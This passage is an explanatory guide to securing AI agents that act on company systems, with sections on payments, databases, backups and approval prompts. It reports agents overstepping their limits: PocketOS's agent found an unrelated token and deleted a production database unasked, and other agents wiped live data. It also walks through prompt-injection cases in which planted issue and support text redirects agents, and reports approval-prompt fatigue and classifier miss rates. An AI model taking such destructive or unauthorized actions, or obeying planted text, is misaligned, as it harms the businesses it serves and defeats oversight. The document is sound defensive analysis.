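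ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed set of tests. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate allowed all ten calls in a separate set of legitimate ones. In a simulated payment service, two models tried to make an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. The tests are small and used mock payments, and one person wrote both the program and the tests. They do show that ScopeGate can block an unauthorized payment even when a model has been fooled into attempting it.

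This works when someone can list the right values in advance. The retailer could require that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, which would stop a note from redirecting the money. A note asking for an undeserved refund to that card would still work. Free text is harder to check because nobody can list every acceptable comment. A check like ScopeGate's would have approved GitLost's comment unless the policy also covered where the comment's contents came from.

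#### Restricting where data can go

A system with data-flow rules labels information by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels as the agent works, and blocks any action that would send private information to a place that isn't allowed to receive it. DelegateGuard traces this approach to Denning's work on permitted information flows, which long predates language models. It reports that RTBAS, a recent version for agents, gave strong protection against attacks like those in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for planted instructions. DelegateGuard presents labels and capabilities as complementary, because labels restrict where data moves and capabilities restrict who may use an authority and for what purpose.

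A crude rule can be enough to stop this kind of attack. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, so an agent that had opened the public repository to read its issues couldn't then open a private one. This rule would probably have stopped GitLost too. It doesn't depend on judging whether text is malicious, so rewording the attack can't defeat it. But a programmer whose task involves two repositories would have to start a new session or ask for an exception, and frequent exceptions would weaken the rule.

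#### Keeping outside text away from the model that acts

Supabase recommends a more ambitious design called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. It uses one model that has access to the tools but doesn't read untrusted data, and a second, quarantined model that reads the data but can't act.

In Dana's case, the acting model would see her question and plan to look up the order, find the delivery date and report it. The quarantined model would read the order record, including the delivery note, and return only a date. Ordinary code would check that the answer was a date before passing it on. A planted refund request would fail because the plan contains no refund and the quarantined model has no tool to issue one.

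The note could still cause the quarantined model to return a wrong date, so the design protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the answer. It suits a request for a delivery date, which Dana can make without anyone knowing what the note contains. If she asks the agent to read a complaint and do whatever is needed, the next step depends on the outsider's text, and the separation hinders the agent. A company also has to control the software that runs the models to use the design. Supabase recommends CaMeL to those running the whole system themselves, which excludes most companies that connect an off-the-shelf assistant.

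#### Lowering privileges after reading

David C favors a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's GitHub issue could then open only what the stranger could. Under this rule, none of the three demonstrations would have leaked anything.

Applied strictly, it would also make Dana's agent much less useful. After reading the delivery note, the agent could do only what the customer could do, such as track that order or request a return, so it couldn't approve a refund. The retailer might have Dana approve refunds on the ordinary web page, or let a separate agent issue them on her typed instructions alone. Either seems better to me than relying on a warning in the prompt, because planted text can't restore the agent's privileges.

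### Private data, outside text and a way out

A reviewer who can't test every model and every attack can instead check whether a single agent's connections give it private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". All three demonstrations involved an agent with this combination.

| Demonstration | Private data | Outside text | Way out |
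|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's server, May 2025 | Private repositories | A public issue | A pull request in a public repository |
| Supabase's server, mid-2025 | Tables that customers couldn't read | A support message | A text field that the attacker could read |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, July 2026 | A private repository | A public issue | A public comment |

Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. A tool such as "send email" is an obvious route, but a comment, ticket or status field also works if an outsider can read it, and even a web search sends its search terms to another company. The reviewer should ask who can see the result of each write, and should not trust a read-only label until someone has listed the agent's other tools.

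Outside text can be just as hard to notice. A record counts as outside text if an outsider could have written any part of it, even if the company keeps it in its own database.

If an agent has all three, the company should remove one or put a firm limit on it in code. Dana's agent needs customer records and can hardly avoid reading delivery notes, so the retailer should limit what the agent can send out. The retailer could let the agent open only the order under discussion and send messages only to the address already on that order. A misled agent might then send a customer a strange message, but the only private data in it would be the customer's own.

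The question is useful for detecting leaks but much less so for damage. An agent that cannot send anything out can still follow a planted instruction to cancel an order or delete a record.

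## Handling operations that delete or overwrite data

An agent can destroy data even when no outsider has misled it. In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* later gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

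### The PocketOS deletion

According to Crane, the agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database.

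The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production database, with a single request to Railway's API that took nine seconds.

The agent called the API directly, without a wrapper or MCP server. But a wrapper that passes calls through unchanged would have sent the same request and got the same result.

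When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action because the model produced it afterwards, but it fits the other facts.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, added statements from both companies about the recovery. The accounts give this timeline:

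| 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The agent deletes the volume on a Friday afternoon. Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes. | Crane |
| 25 April | Rental businesses open without their recent bookings. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup and rebuilds what it can from payment records, calendars and emails. After more than 30 hours, Railway still can't say whether it can recover the rest. | Crane |
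| 26 April | Crane announces that the data is back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. | Leib |
| 28 April | Railway announces that deletions through its API now have a 48-hour undo period. | Abdelwahab |

Crane thought the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the older API route set off further deletions, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data center fails. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specified which copy the data was restored from. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help, which took more than a day to get.

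Railway staff already knew that the API lacked the dashboard's safeguard. On 13 April, a customer asked for help after using the same API operation to delete the wrong one of two volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. The thread records no recovery. The customer described the mistake as their own and did not mention an agent. Railway had announced in August 2025 that users could restore deleted volumes (*Changelog #0252*, 2025), so the API lagged behind the dashboard by about eight months.

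### How Crane and Railway divide the blame

Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. He also accepts one mistake of his own, saying in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* that PocketOS shouldn't have had a production key on its computer. Railway accepts part of the blame for the token and the API.

| | Crane's view | Railway's view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It broke written rules against destructive actions, and such rules can't stop a model | It treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else |
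| Token | Railway gave no warning that a token for domains could delete volumes | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| API | It deleted production data without asking for confirmation | An older route lacked the delay, which Railway has now added |
| Customer | PocketOS kept a production key on its computer | The customer's agent had a token with full permissions |

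Railway had some scoped tokens, although Crane writes that it had none. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But none of them is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed to manage production domains, even a token limited to the production environment might have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

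Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes a security executive, Ram Varadarajan, who asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a safeguard to cut it off. But according to Crane, nobody gave the agent this token, and the agent searched for one itself. A company therefore has to list every secret an agent could find on the machine, as well as the credentials it deliberately assigned to the agent.

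The evidence is strongest for the API's role, because Railway's staff had described the missing safeguard before the incident and the company changed the API afterwards. Railway also confirms the agent's request and the token's broad access. The evidence for the staging job, the rules the agent broke and its choice to delete the volume comes mainly from Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

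### Whether Railway's MCP server is safer

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server as a better option for agents. It has a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. He concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" when using it.

When Railway's server launched in April 2026, De Arkland listed its seven tools in *Better Rails for Agents* and planned to cut the number further. None of the seven deleted a volume directly. By December, Railway listed 61 tools, including some that delete backups, change the backup schedule and switch off continuous backup. A company that approved the server in April would need to review it again.

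An agent could do more than even the list of seven suggested, because one tool passes requests in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, which has its own tools. Abdelwahab writes that this agent presents every destructive operation for the user to review first. Two customers who used Railway's agent without an outside agent describe a different experience. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking it to analyze a connection error and says it deleted the database and its disk. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux (2026) reports asking it to set up a new program and says it connected the program to the production database, which the program then overwrote. Both accounts give only the customer's side.

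The choice of projects also offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only to users who connect through OAuth. The default connection reuses the user's own login, according to Railway's command reference, so an agent may reach everything the user can. Railway's documentation still advises limiting the server to non-critical environments where possible, which is sensible and more cautious than Abdelwahab's position.

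Community servers can expose even more operations. One has a tool that deletes a Railway volume, as documented in Glama's *volume_delete*. Another, *railway-mcp*, is advertised as having more than 146 tools and covering Railway's entire API, including tools to delete backups and the policies that create them. A wrapper using one of these servers could pass on a request like the one PocketOS's agent sent directly.

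Railway's server might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion either. It removes one reason to keep tokens in files, but PocketOS had created its token for another purpose, so the agent could still have found it and bypassed the server.

### Other reported deletions

Three other incidents often come up alongside PocketOS. None of the published accounts describes a wrapper.

| Incident | What was lost | How the agent had access | Evidence |
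|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The contents of a customer's database | The agent belonged to Replit's own service | A brief press account |
| Supabase and Prisma, July 2026 | 22 tables, mostly recoverable | A direct connection to the database | One developer's post on Reddit |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | The finished edit, but not the raw footage | Server access, if there was an agent | Unnamed sources, contradicted by the broadcaster |

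Replit is a service for building applications with AI. The Information reported that it deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission.

The Supabase case shows how an operation can be destructive without looking like it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma makes this comparison using a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the live database instead.

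The reset affected users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old files that Prisma used for the rebuild didn't include them. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources. A similar accident can happen without an agent. In August, *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (jguilhermesl, 2026) reported the same mistake on another company's live database and didn't mention an agent.

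The reported deletion of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* shouldn't be attributed to an AI agent on present evidence. On 14 October, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) noted that the claim came from unnamed sources and that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* named the agent in its headline but also included TV4's explanation of "the human factor".

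*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation blamed human error and a failed backup and found that AI had played no part. TV4 has an interest in the outcome, but the only evidence against its finding is anonymous. The editors have to recut the season from the raw footage, which has delayed its launch until 2027.

### How often models make such mistakes

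These incidents don't show how often agents delete the wrong thing, because nobody has counted the comparable jobs that went well. Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Opus 5 each made a serious mistake, but two cases can't show whether the newer model makes them less often.

Cooper told Crane that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how a model behaves. Abdelwahab adds that Railway continuously tests its own agent on real cases. Neither gave a failure rate. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models often turned to a needlessly powerful tool after an ordinary one had failed, much as PocketOS's agent did after the credential error. But the experiment measured which tools the models chose, not how much data an agent would destroy.

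A company can run its own test on a disposable copy of its system. For instance, it could give the agent a routine job, make a credential fail, leave a deletion tool available and count how often the agent uses it. The test needs many runs, because an agent that deletes nothing in 50 independent runs could still have a true deletion rate as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 runs without a deletion, the limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to jobs like the one tested, and the company would have to repeat the test when it changes the model.

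If 1% of such jobs led to a deletion, an agent that does 20 a day would cause one about once a week. The system therefore has to make mistakes recoverable.

### Soft delete

With a soft delete, the system marks data as deleted and removes it only after a waiting period. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms that the company has added an undo period to its API. Crane noticed PocketOS's data loss within minutes and, with an undo period, could have reversed it that afternoon.

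The window for restoring deleted data has to be longer than the time a loss might go unnoticed. If an agent deletes the retailer's reporting database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before the manager opens the sales report at 9 a.m. on Monday. An alert can help people notice the loss in time. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway emails a link for restoring it.

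Soft delete also covers only the operations its designers included. Railway's version covers deleting a whole volume, but not a command that removes tables inside a database and leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports losing an active business's bookings, customers and financial records that way. A reply in the thread explained that this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the deletion happened at the level of Railway's infrastructure.

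Overwriting needs its own protection. If the agent replaces a customer's address with the wrong one, there is no deleted record to restore, so the order system has to keep the earlier version.

The backend is the best place for these safeguards, because an agent can bypass a wrapper. If the retailer can't change the order system, it can have the wrapper mark orders as hidden and give the wrapper's credential no permission to delete them. A separate job, with a credential that agents can't reach, can remove hidden orders after 30 days. Without this separation, an agent might hide an order and then permanently delete all the hidden orders to tidy up.

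### Previews

A preview shows what an operation would change before it runs. PerSQL's *Propose / apply* describes a version for databases. The agent submits a proposed change, and the service returns an approval token and an estimate of how many rows the change would affect. The change takes effect only when the agent or a person sends back the token, which expires and works only once.

Suppose Dana asks her agent to correct one customer's email address, and the preview shows that the change would affect 137 rows. The wrapper's code can reject the change without relying on the model or Dana to notice the problem, because a correction for one customer should affect one row.

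A row count doesn't reveal every mistake. In antjanlaban's case, a preview would have shown one volume, as expected, but it was the wrong one. A useful preview would also have given the volume's name, environment and time of last use, because a volume labelled as production and last written to four seconds ago is hard to mistake for an unused disk.

The data may also change between the preview and the operation, so the system should check it again just before making the change. A preview adds little protection if the agent can approve its own proposal. Railway's local MCP server returns a preview of a destructive operation and requires a second call with a confirmation value, but the agent can supply that value itself unless the host asks a person to confirm.

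The preview itself has to be harmless. In the Supabase case, the agent lost the data while comparing structures, a step many developers would expect to be safe. Before relying on a preview or test mode, the retailer should run it on a disposable database and check that nothing has changed.

### Separate environments

PocketOS's agent was working in a separate staging environment, but the separation failed because the token on the computer also worked in production. Each environment needs its own credentials, and the production ones should be stored where the agent can't read them. Giving the environments different names, or telling the agent which one it is in, doesn't prevent it from accessing production.

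The same weakness appears in the Supabase case, where the agent had the address of the live database and could use that database as a scratch database. In denseflux's account, the agent put the production database's details into a new program's settings. Neither agent could have made this mistake if it had been unable to read those details.

To test the separation, an engineer can log in as the agent does and try every credential on the machine against production. All of them should fail. This takes more effort than checking the agent's settings, but checking the settings wouldn't have revealed the token that PocketOS's agent found.

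Separate environments suit agents that write or test software, but Dana's agent needs to work with real orders, so the retailer has to rely on narrow permissions and the ability to undo changes.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Railway offers several kinds of backup, which differ in how much recent data a customer would lose when restoring from them. Railway's *Backups* describes scheduled copies of a volume, with daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a continuous archive that can restore a database to a chosen moment.

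If a retailer backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the backup lacks 14 hours of orders. A continuous archive of changes could restore nearly all of them. It also helps when nobody notices a bad overwrite for a few days, because an engineer can restore the database to the moment just before the overwrite.

Where the backup is stored also matters. In December 2026, Railway's documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The continuous archive is safer because it goes to a separate storage bucket, but an agent may still be able to delete it, since the local version of Railway's MCP server has a tool for removing buckets and works with the user's own login.

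At least one copy should belong to a different account, with a credential that isn't on any machine the agent uses. The job that makes the copies should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones. Managing a second account takes extra work, and the retailer has to pay for the storage, but this copy survives even if the agent finds the most powerful key to the main account.

Companies often discover problems with their backups only when they need them. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old, and TV4 blamed a failed backup for its loss. Denseflux had no backup. Railway's support bot first said that the customer's cheaper plan included backups, then corrected itself. The bot also refused to restore the data, because Railway's policy treats its agent's actions as the customer's own. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* rightly calls a backup unverified until someone has restored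 it. A trial restore also shows how long recovery takes, which Crane still didn't know after 30 hours.

A restored database may no longer match other systems. After PocketOS restored an old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. If the retailer restored its orders to Tuesday's state, Wednesday's refunds would be missing from its records even though the money had left its bank account. Someone would have to compare the records with the bank account before an agent resumed issuing refunds.

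### Retries that don't repeat a write

A write can also do harm if it runs twice. Suppose Dana asks her agent to refund $40 for a broken lamp. The order system pays the refund, but a network fault stops its reply from reaching the agent. The agent can't tell whether the refund failed or only the reply did, so it tries again.

Gaikwad recommends giving each write an identifier, called an idempotency key, that stays the same on every attempt. The order system stores the identifier with the result and looks it up when another request arrives.

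| Step | Without an identifier | With identifier R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Pays $40 | Pays $40 and stores R1 with the result |
| Reply gets lost | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
| Second request | Pays another $40 | Finds R1, pays nothing and returns the first result |
| Total paid | $80 | $40 |

The protection fails if the second request has a new identifier. In Gaikwad's sample tool, the identifier is one of the inputs, so the model has to repeat it correctly. It would be safer for ordinary code in the host to create R1 when Dana makes her request and attach it to every attempt. If a second lamp in the same order turns out to be broken, its refund needs a new identifier, R2. If that refund reused R1, the order system would return the old result and the customer would not be refunded for the second lamp.

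The order system should reject a request that reuses R1 with a different amount or order number, because the mismatch means something has gone wrong. It also has to store the identifier for longer than an agent might keep retrying the request. If it deletes R1 after an hour and the agent resumes the job after two, the customer gets $80 again.

Clear error messages can prevent some unnecessary retries. Gaikwad suggests a field that shows whether the agent can try again, so the model doesn't have to guess from the wording. When one request changes many records, the reply should give the result for each, so the agent can repeat only the failures. Neither measure helps when the reply never arrives, so the identifier is still necessary. Gaikwad also points to an IETF working group's draft for a standard way to send these identifiers.

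Some writes are safe to repeat without a request identifier. If the agent asks twice to delete order 48213, the second request has no effect, but if it asks twice to delete the oldest unpaid order, it deletes two different orders. Tools should therefore require the agent to specify the exact record.

An agent can safely repeat "set the stock to 11" immediately, but repeating "reduce the stock by one" subtracts a second item. However, setting an exact value can erase someone else's change. Suppose the agent reads a stock of 12 and plans to remove one broken lamp. Before it writes, a customer buys a lamp and the stock falls to 11. The agent then sets the stock to 11, although only ten lamps are left. To prevent this, the order system can give each record a version number and refuse a write based on an old version. The agent then has to reread the record, which now shows 11 lamps, and set the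 stock to ten.

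## Asking a person to approve the agent's actions

Undo periods and backups protect data inside a company's own systems, but they can't recall a sent email or a refund that has already reached a customer's bank. For actions like these, many companies have the agent ask a person for approval first.

An approval prompt restores only part of the supervision that designers of older APIs took for granted. A clerk who canceled an order had already read the customer's message, opened the order and decided what to do. Someone answering a prompt has done none of this, and has a few seconds to work out why the agent chose the action and whether it is right.

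### Where to ask

The approval prompt can come from the host, the wrapper or the backend. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that hosts ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show a tool's inputs before calling it. The host has Dana's message, which helps her judge whether an action fits her request, but it may have only the order number, not the order's details.

A wrapper can look up the order before asking for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets it pause a tool call and have the host display a form, or send the user to a page on the service's own website. The user can accept, decline or close the form without choosing, and the wrapper should proceed only if the user accepts. With a web page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it, so the wrapper still has to check what the user did there. Some hosts support neither method,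 and a wrapper that goes ahead without asking on those hosts has no approval step.

Few wrappers ask a person to approve the agent's actions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 1,000 code repositories and estimated that about 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation on the server's side. The study's software missed most of the destructive tools in a 40-repository check, so the estimate depends heavily on that small sample. However, the estimate stayed between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools was left out.

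The backend is the hardest place to add an approval prompt, because someone has to change the old system. It is also the only one of the three places where the prompt applies to an agent that calls the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did.

| Where the prompt comes from | What it can show | How an agent's call could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the tool's name and its inputs | The user turns prompts off or uses another host |
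| Wrapper | The inputs and the record they refer to | The agent calls the API directly |
| Backend | The record, its environment and whether the action can be undone | The agent holds a credential that can approve its own request |

### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

A host that doesn't ask about every call needs a way to tell a lookup from a deletion. MCP has optional labels for this, called annotations, which the server's developer writes. One marks a tool as read-only, and another shows whether a tool that makes changes can destroy something or only adds to what is there. According to Model Context Protocol (March 2026), hosts mostly use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. A host might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show one for a destructive tool. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive.

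The protocol does not ensure that labels are accurate. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files, so hosts must treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. The protocol's maintainers call the labels hints for this reason. If safety depends on a tool being read-only, something must enforce that restriction, such as a read-only database account.

Labels from honest developers can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. The study covered descriptions, not labels, but the server's developer writes both, and either can become outdated when the code changes.

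Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools in a random sample of 195 servers. Each server had labels on all of its tools or on none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted labels on 98,291 tools in the official registry in July 2026. Of these, 52.8% had the destructive label but were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Excluding the largest publisher, the share was 26.0%. The study concludes that a label's presence is little evidence that anyone chose it.

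Even an accurate label leaves out much of what an approver needs to know. It describes the tool in general, so deleting a test record and deleting the main order database can carry the same label. Agents also usually get no indication of whether a tool's effects are reversible (Dumbris, 2026, *MCP Tool Annotations*).

### How many applications ask

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) measured how often the applications that connect to MCP servers ask for approval. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped repositories with fewer than ten stars and used the language model GPT-5 to pick out the applications, which left 1,723. They read 50 of these to define the kinds of control, then used a smaller model to label the rest from selected files. That model's labels were right 96.5% of the time in a check of 30 randomly chosen applications.

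| Control | What it does | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records activity but prevents nothing | 90.8% |
| Enable/disable list | Lets the user switch servers or tools on or off in advance | 77.2% |
| Blocking approval | Holds each call until the user allows or refuses it | 37.2% |

In the other 62.8% of applications, an enabled tool runs as soon as the model requests it. The NextChat application sends the request straight to the server and only logs it, whereas ChatMCP shows a dialog the user has to answer. A fifth of the applications have neither an approval step nor a list.

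The 62.8% probably overstates the gap for office workers like Dana. About 22% of the applications are tools for building or testing AI systems and 10% are infrastructure, and some of these may have no user to ask. The sample is also entirely open source, so commercial products may differ. On the other hand, an approval step in the code doesn't mean people use it. The application 5ire, for example, lets users permanently approve a tool at the first prompt.

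Approval matters more as agents go beyond looking things up and start changing them. Majeed and colleagues cite research by Stein in which tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How people answer prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

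The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check. The decline over a session fits users' reports of fatigue, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off, and 62% of users have at some point worked without them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

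Independent surveys also find that inattention is common. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The type most often approved this way was access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools, at 36%. The habit was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code as among the rest (61% against 67%). It was more common among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this gap remained after adjusting for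 how much they used agents. The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning staff about past incidents will make them read approval prompts.

The wording of approval prompts is another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

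### Two prompts for the same deletion

Suppose Sam, an engineer at the retailer, asks an agent to free up space in the staging environment. The agent picks the wrong storage volume and requests permission to delete it. Sam might see either of these prompts:

| | Raw call | Descriptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | delete_volume | Delete a storage volume |
| Resource | vol-7c19e4 | "orders-main", the live order database |
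| Environment | Not shown | Production |
| Recent use | Not shown | 212 orders in the past hour |
| Can it be undone? | Not shown | No, deletion is immediate and permanent |

To judge the raw call, Sam would have to look up the identifier in another window. If he has already approved 30 similar requests that day, he probably won't. The descriptive prompt shows that the volume is in production, and Sam asked for work on staging, so he can see the mistake without looking anything up.

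The backend, not the model, must supply the details in the approval prompt. PocketOS's agent apparently misidentified the volume it was deleting as a staging volume, so a prompt it wrote could have repeated the error. Anything the prompt says about undoing the deletion must also be true for the route the request will take. When Railway's undo period covered only deletions made through its dashboard, mentioning it would have falsely reassured someone approving an API call. If someone changes the request after approval, the system should ask again.

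Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt show whether and how an action can be undone. The studies above don't directly compare the two kinds of prompt, but Wu and colleagues offer some indirect support. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

### The case for approving every write

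If a person approves every write, nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous. This suits an agent that mostly looks things up. Dana's agent might start five returns a day, which is few enough for her to read every prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a stricter version with people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked for approval of every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's plain-language descriptions of each action may explain the difference, but so may the short sessions and the different actions. Twelve of the 34 still let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

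Approving every write by a coding agent that makes hundreds of changes a day is likely to cause the fatigue that leads people to turn prompts off. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a compromise, used in a system for running scientific computing jobs. By default, the agent can read freely and can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Changes elsewhere need approval, partly because the agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings. Submitting a job always needs approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

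None of this covers reads, so a misled agent could still leak a customer's address through a web search.

### The case for approving only irreversible actions

With this approach, the retailer would let the agent hide an order without asking Dana, since staff can restore it for 30 days, and would ask her to approve only actions that nobody can reverse. Salerno and colleagues likewise suggest stronger warnings or extra confirmation when recovery is difficult.

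A list of deletion tools is too narrow for deciding which actions need approval, because sending an email, publishing a comment and paying a refund delete nothing but are hard to reverse. The approach also misses harm that builds up from small, reversible changes. If an agent overwrites 500 customer addresses, someone can restore each one, but parcels may go to the wrong homes before anybody notices.

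Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers either. For a second group in Yan's study, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing prompts could help more over a full working day.

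A third group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, mostly because people approved them when asked. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. If the retailer already knows that agents should never delete customer accounts, it should block that itself instead of leaving the choice to Dana.

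### The case for automatic checks

Unlike a person, an automatic check doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

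The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and that rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

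The other 11%, or 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, would have run without anyone seeing them. In a separate test with attacks built by Apollo Research, a safety company, the classifier still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

Auto mode's results against planted instructions look better. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead agents that used a browser through a thin MCP wrapper, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the checks and prompts turned off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against a current one may succeed more often. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

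An automatic check on a wrapper's calls can have the same problem as Sam. If it receives only "vol-7c19e4", it can't identify the volume as being in production. Anthropic gives its classifier the state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the retailer would need to supply similar details about its orders and volumes. Tool descriptions aren't enough to replace those details. Yan built a separate classifier that sorted tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

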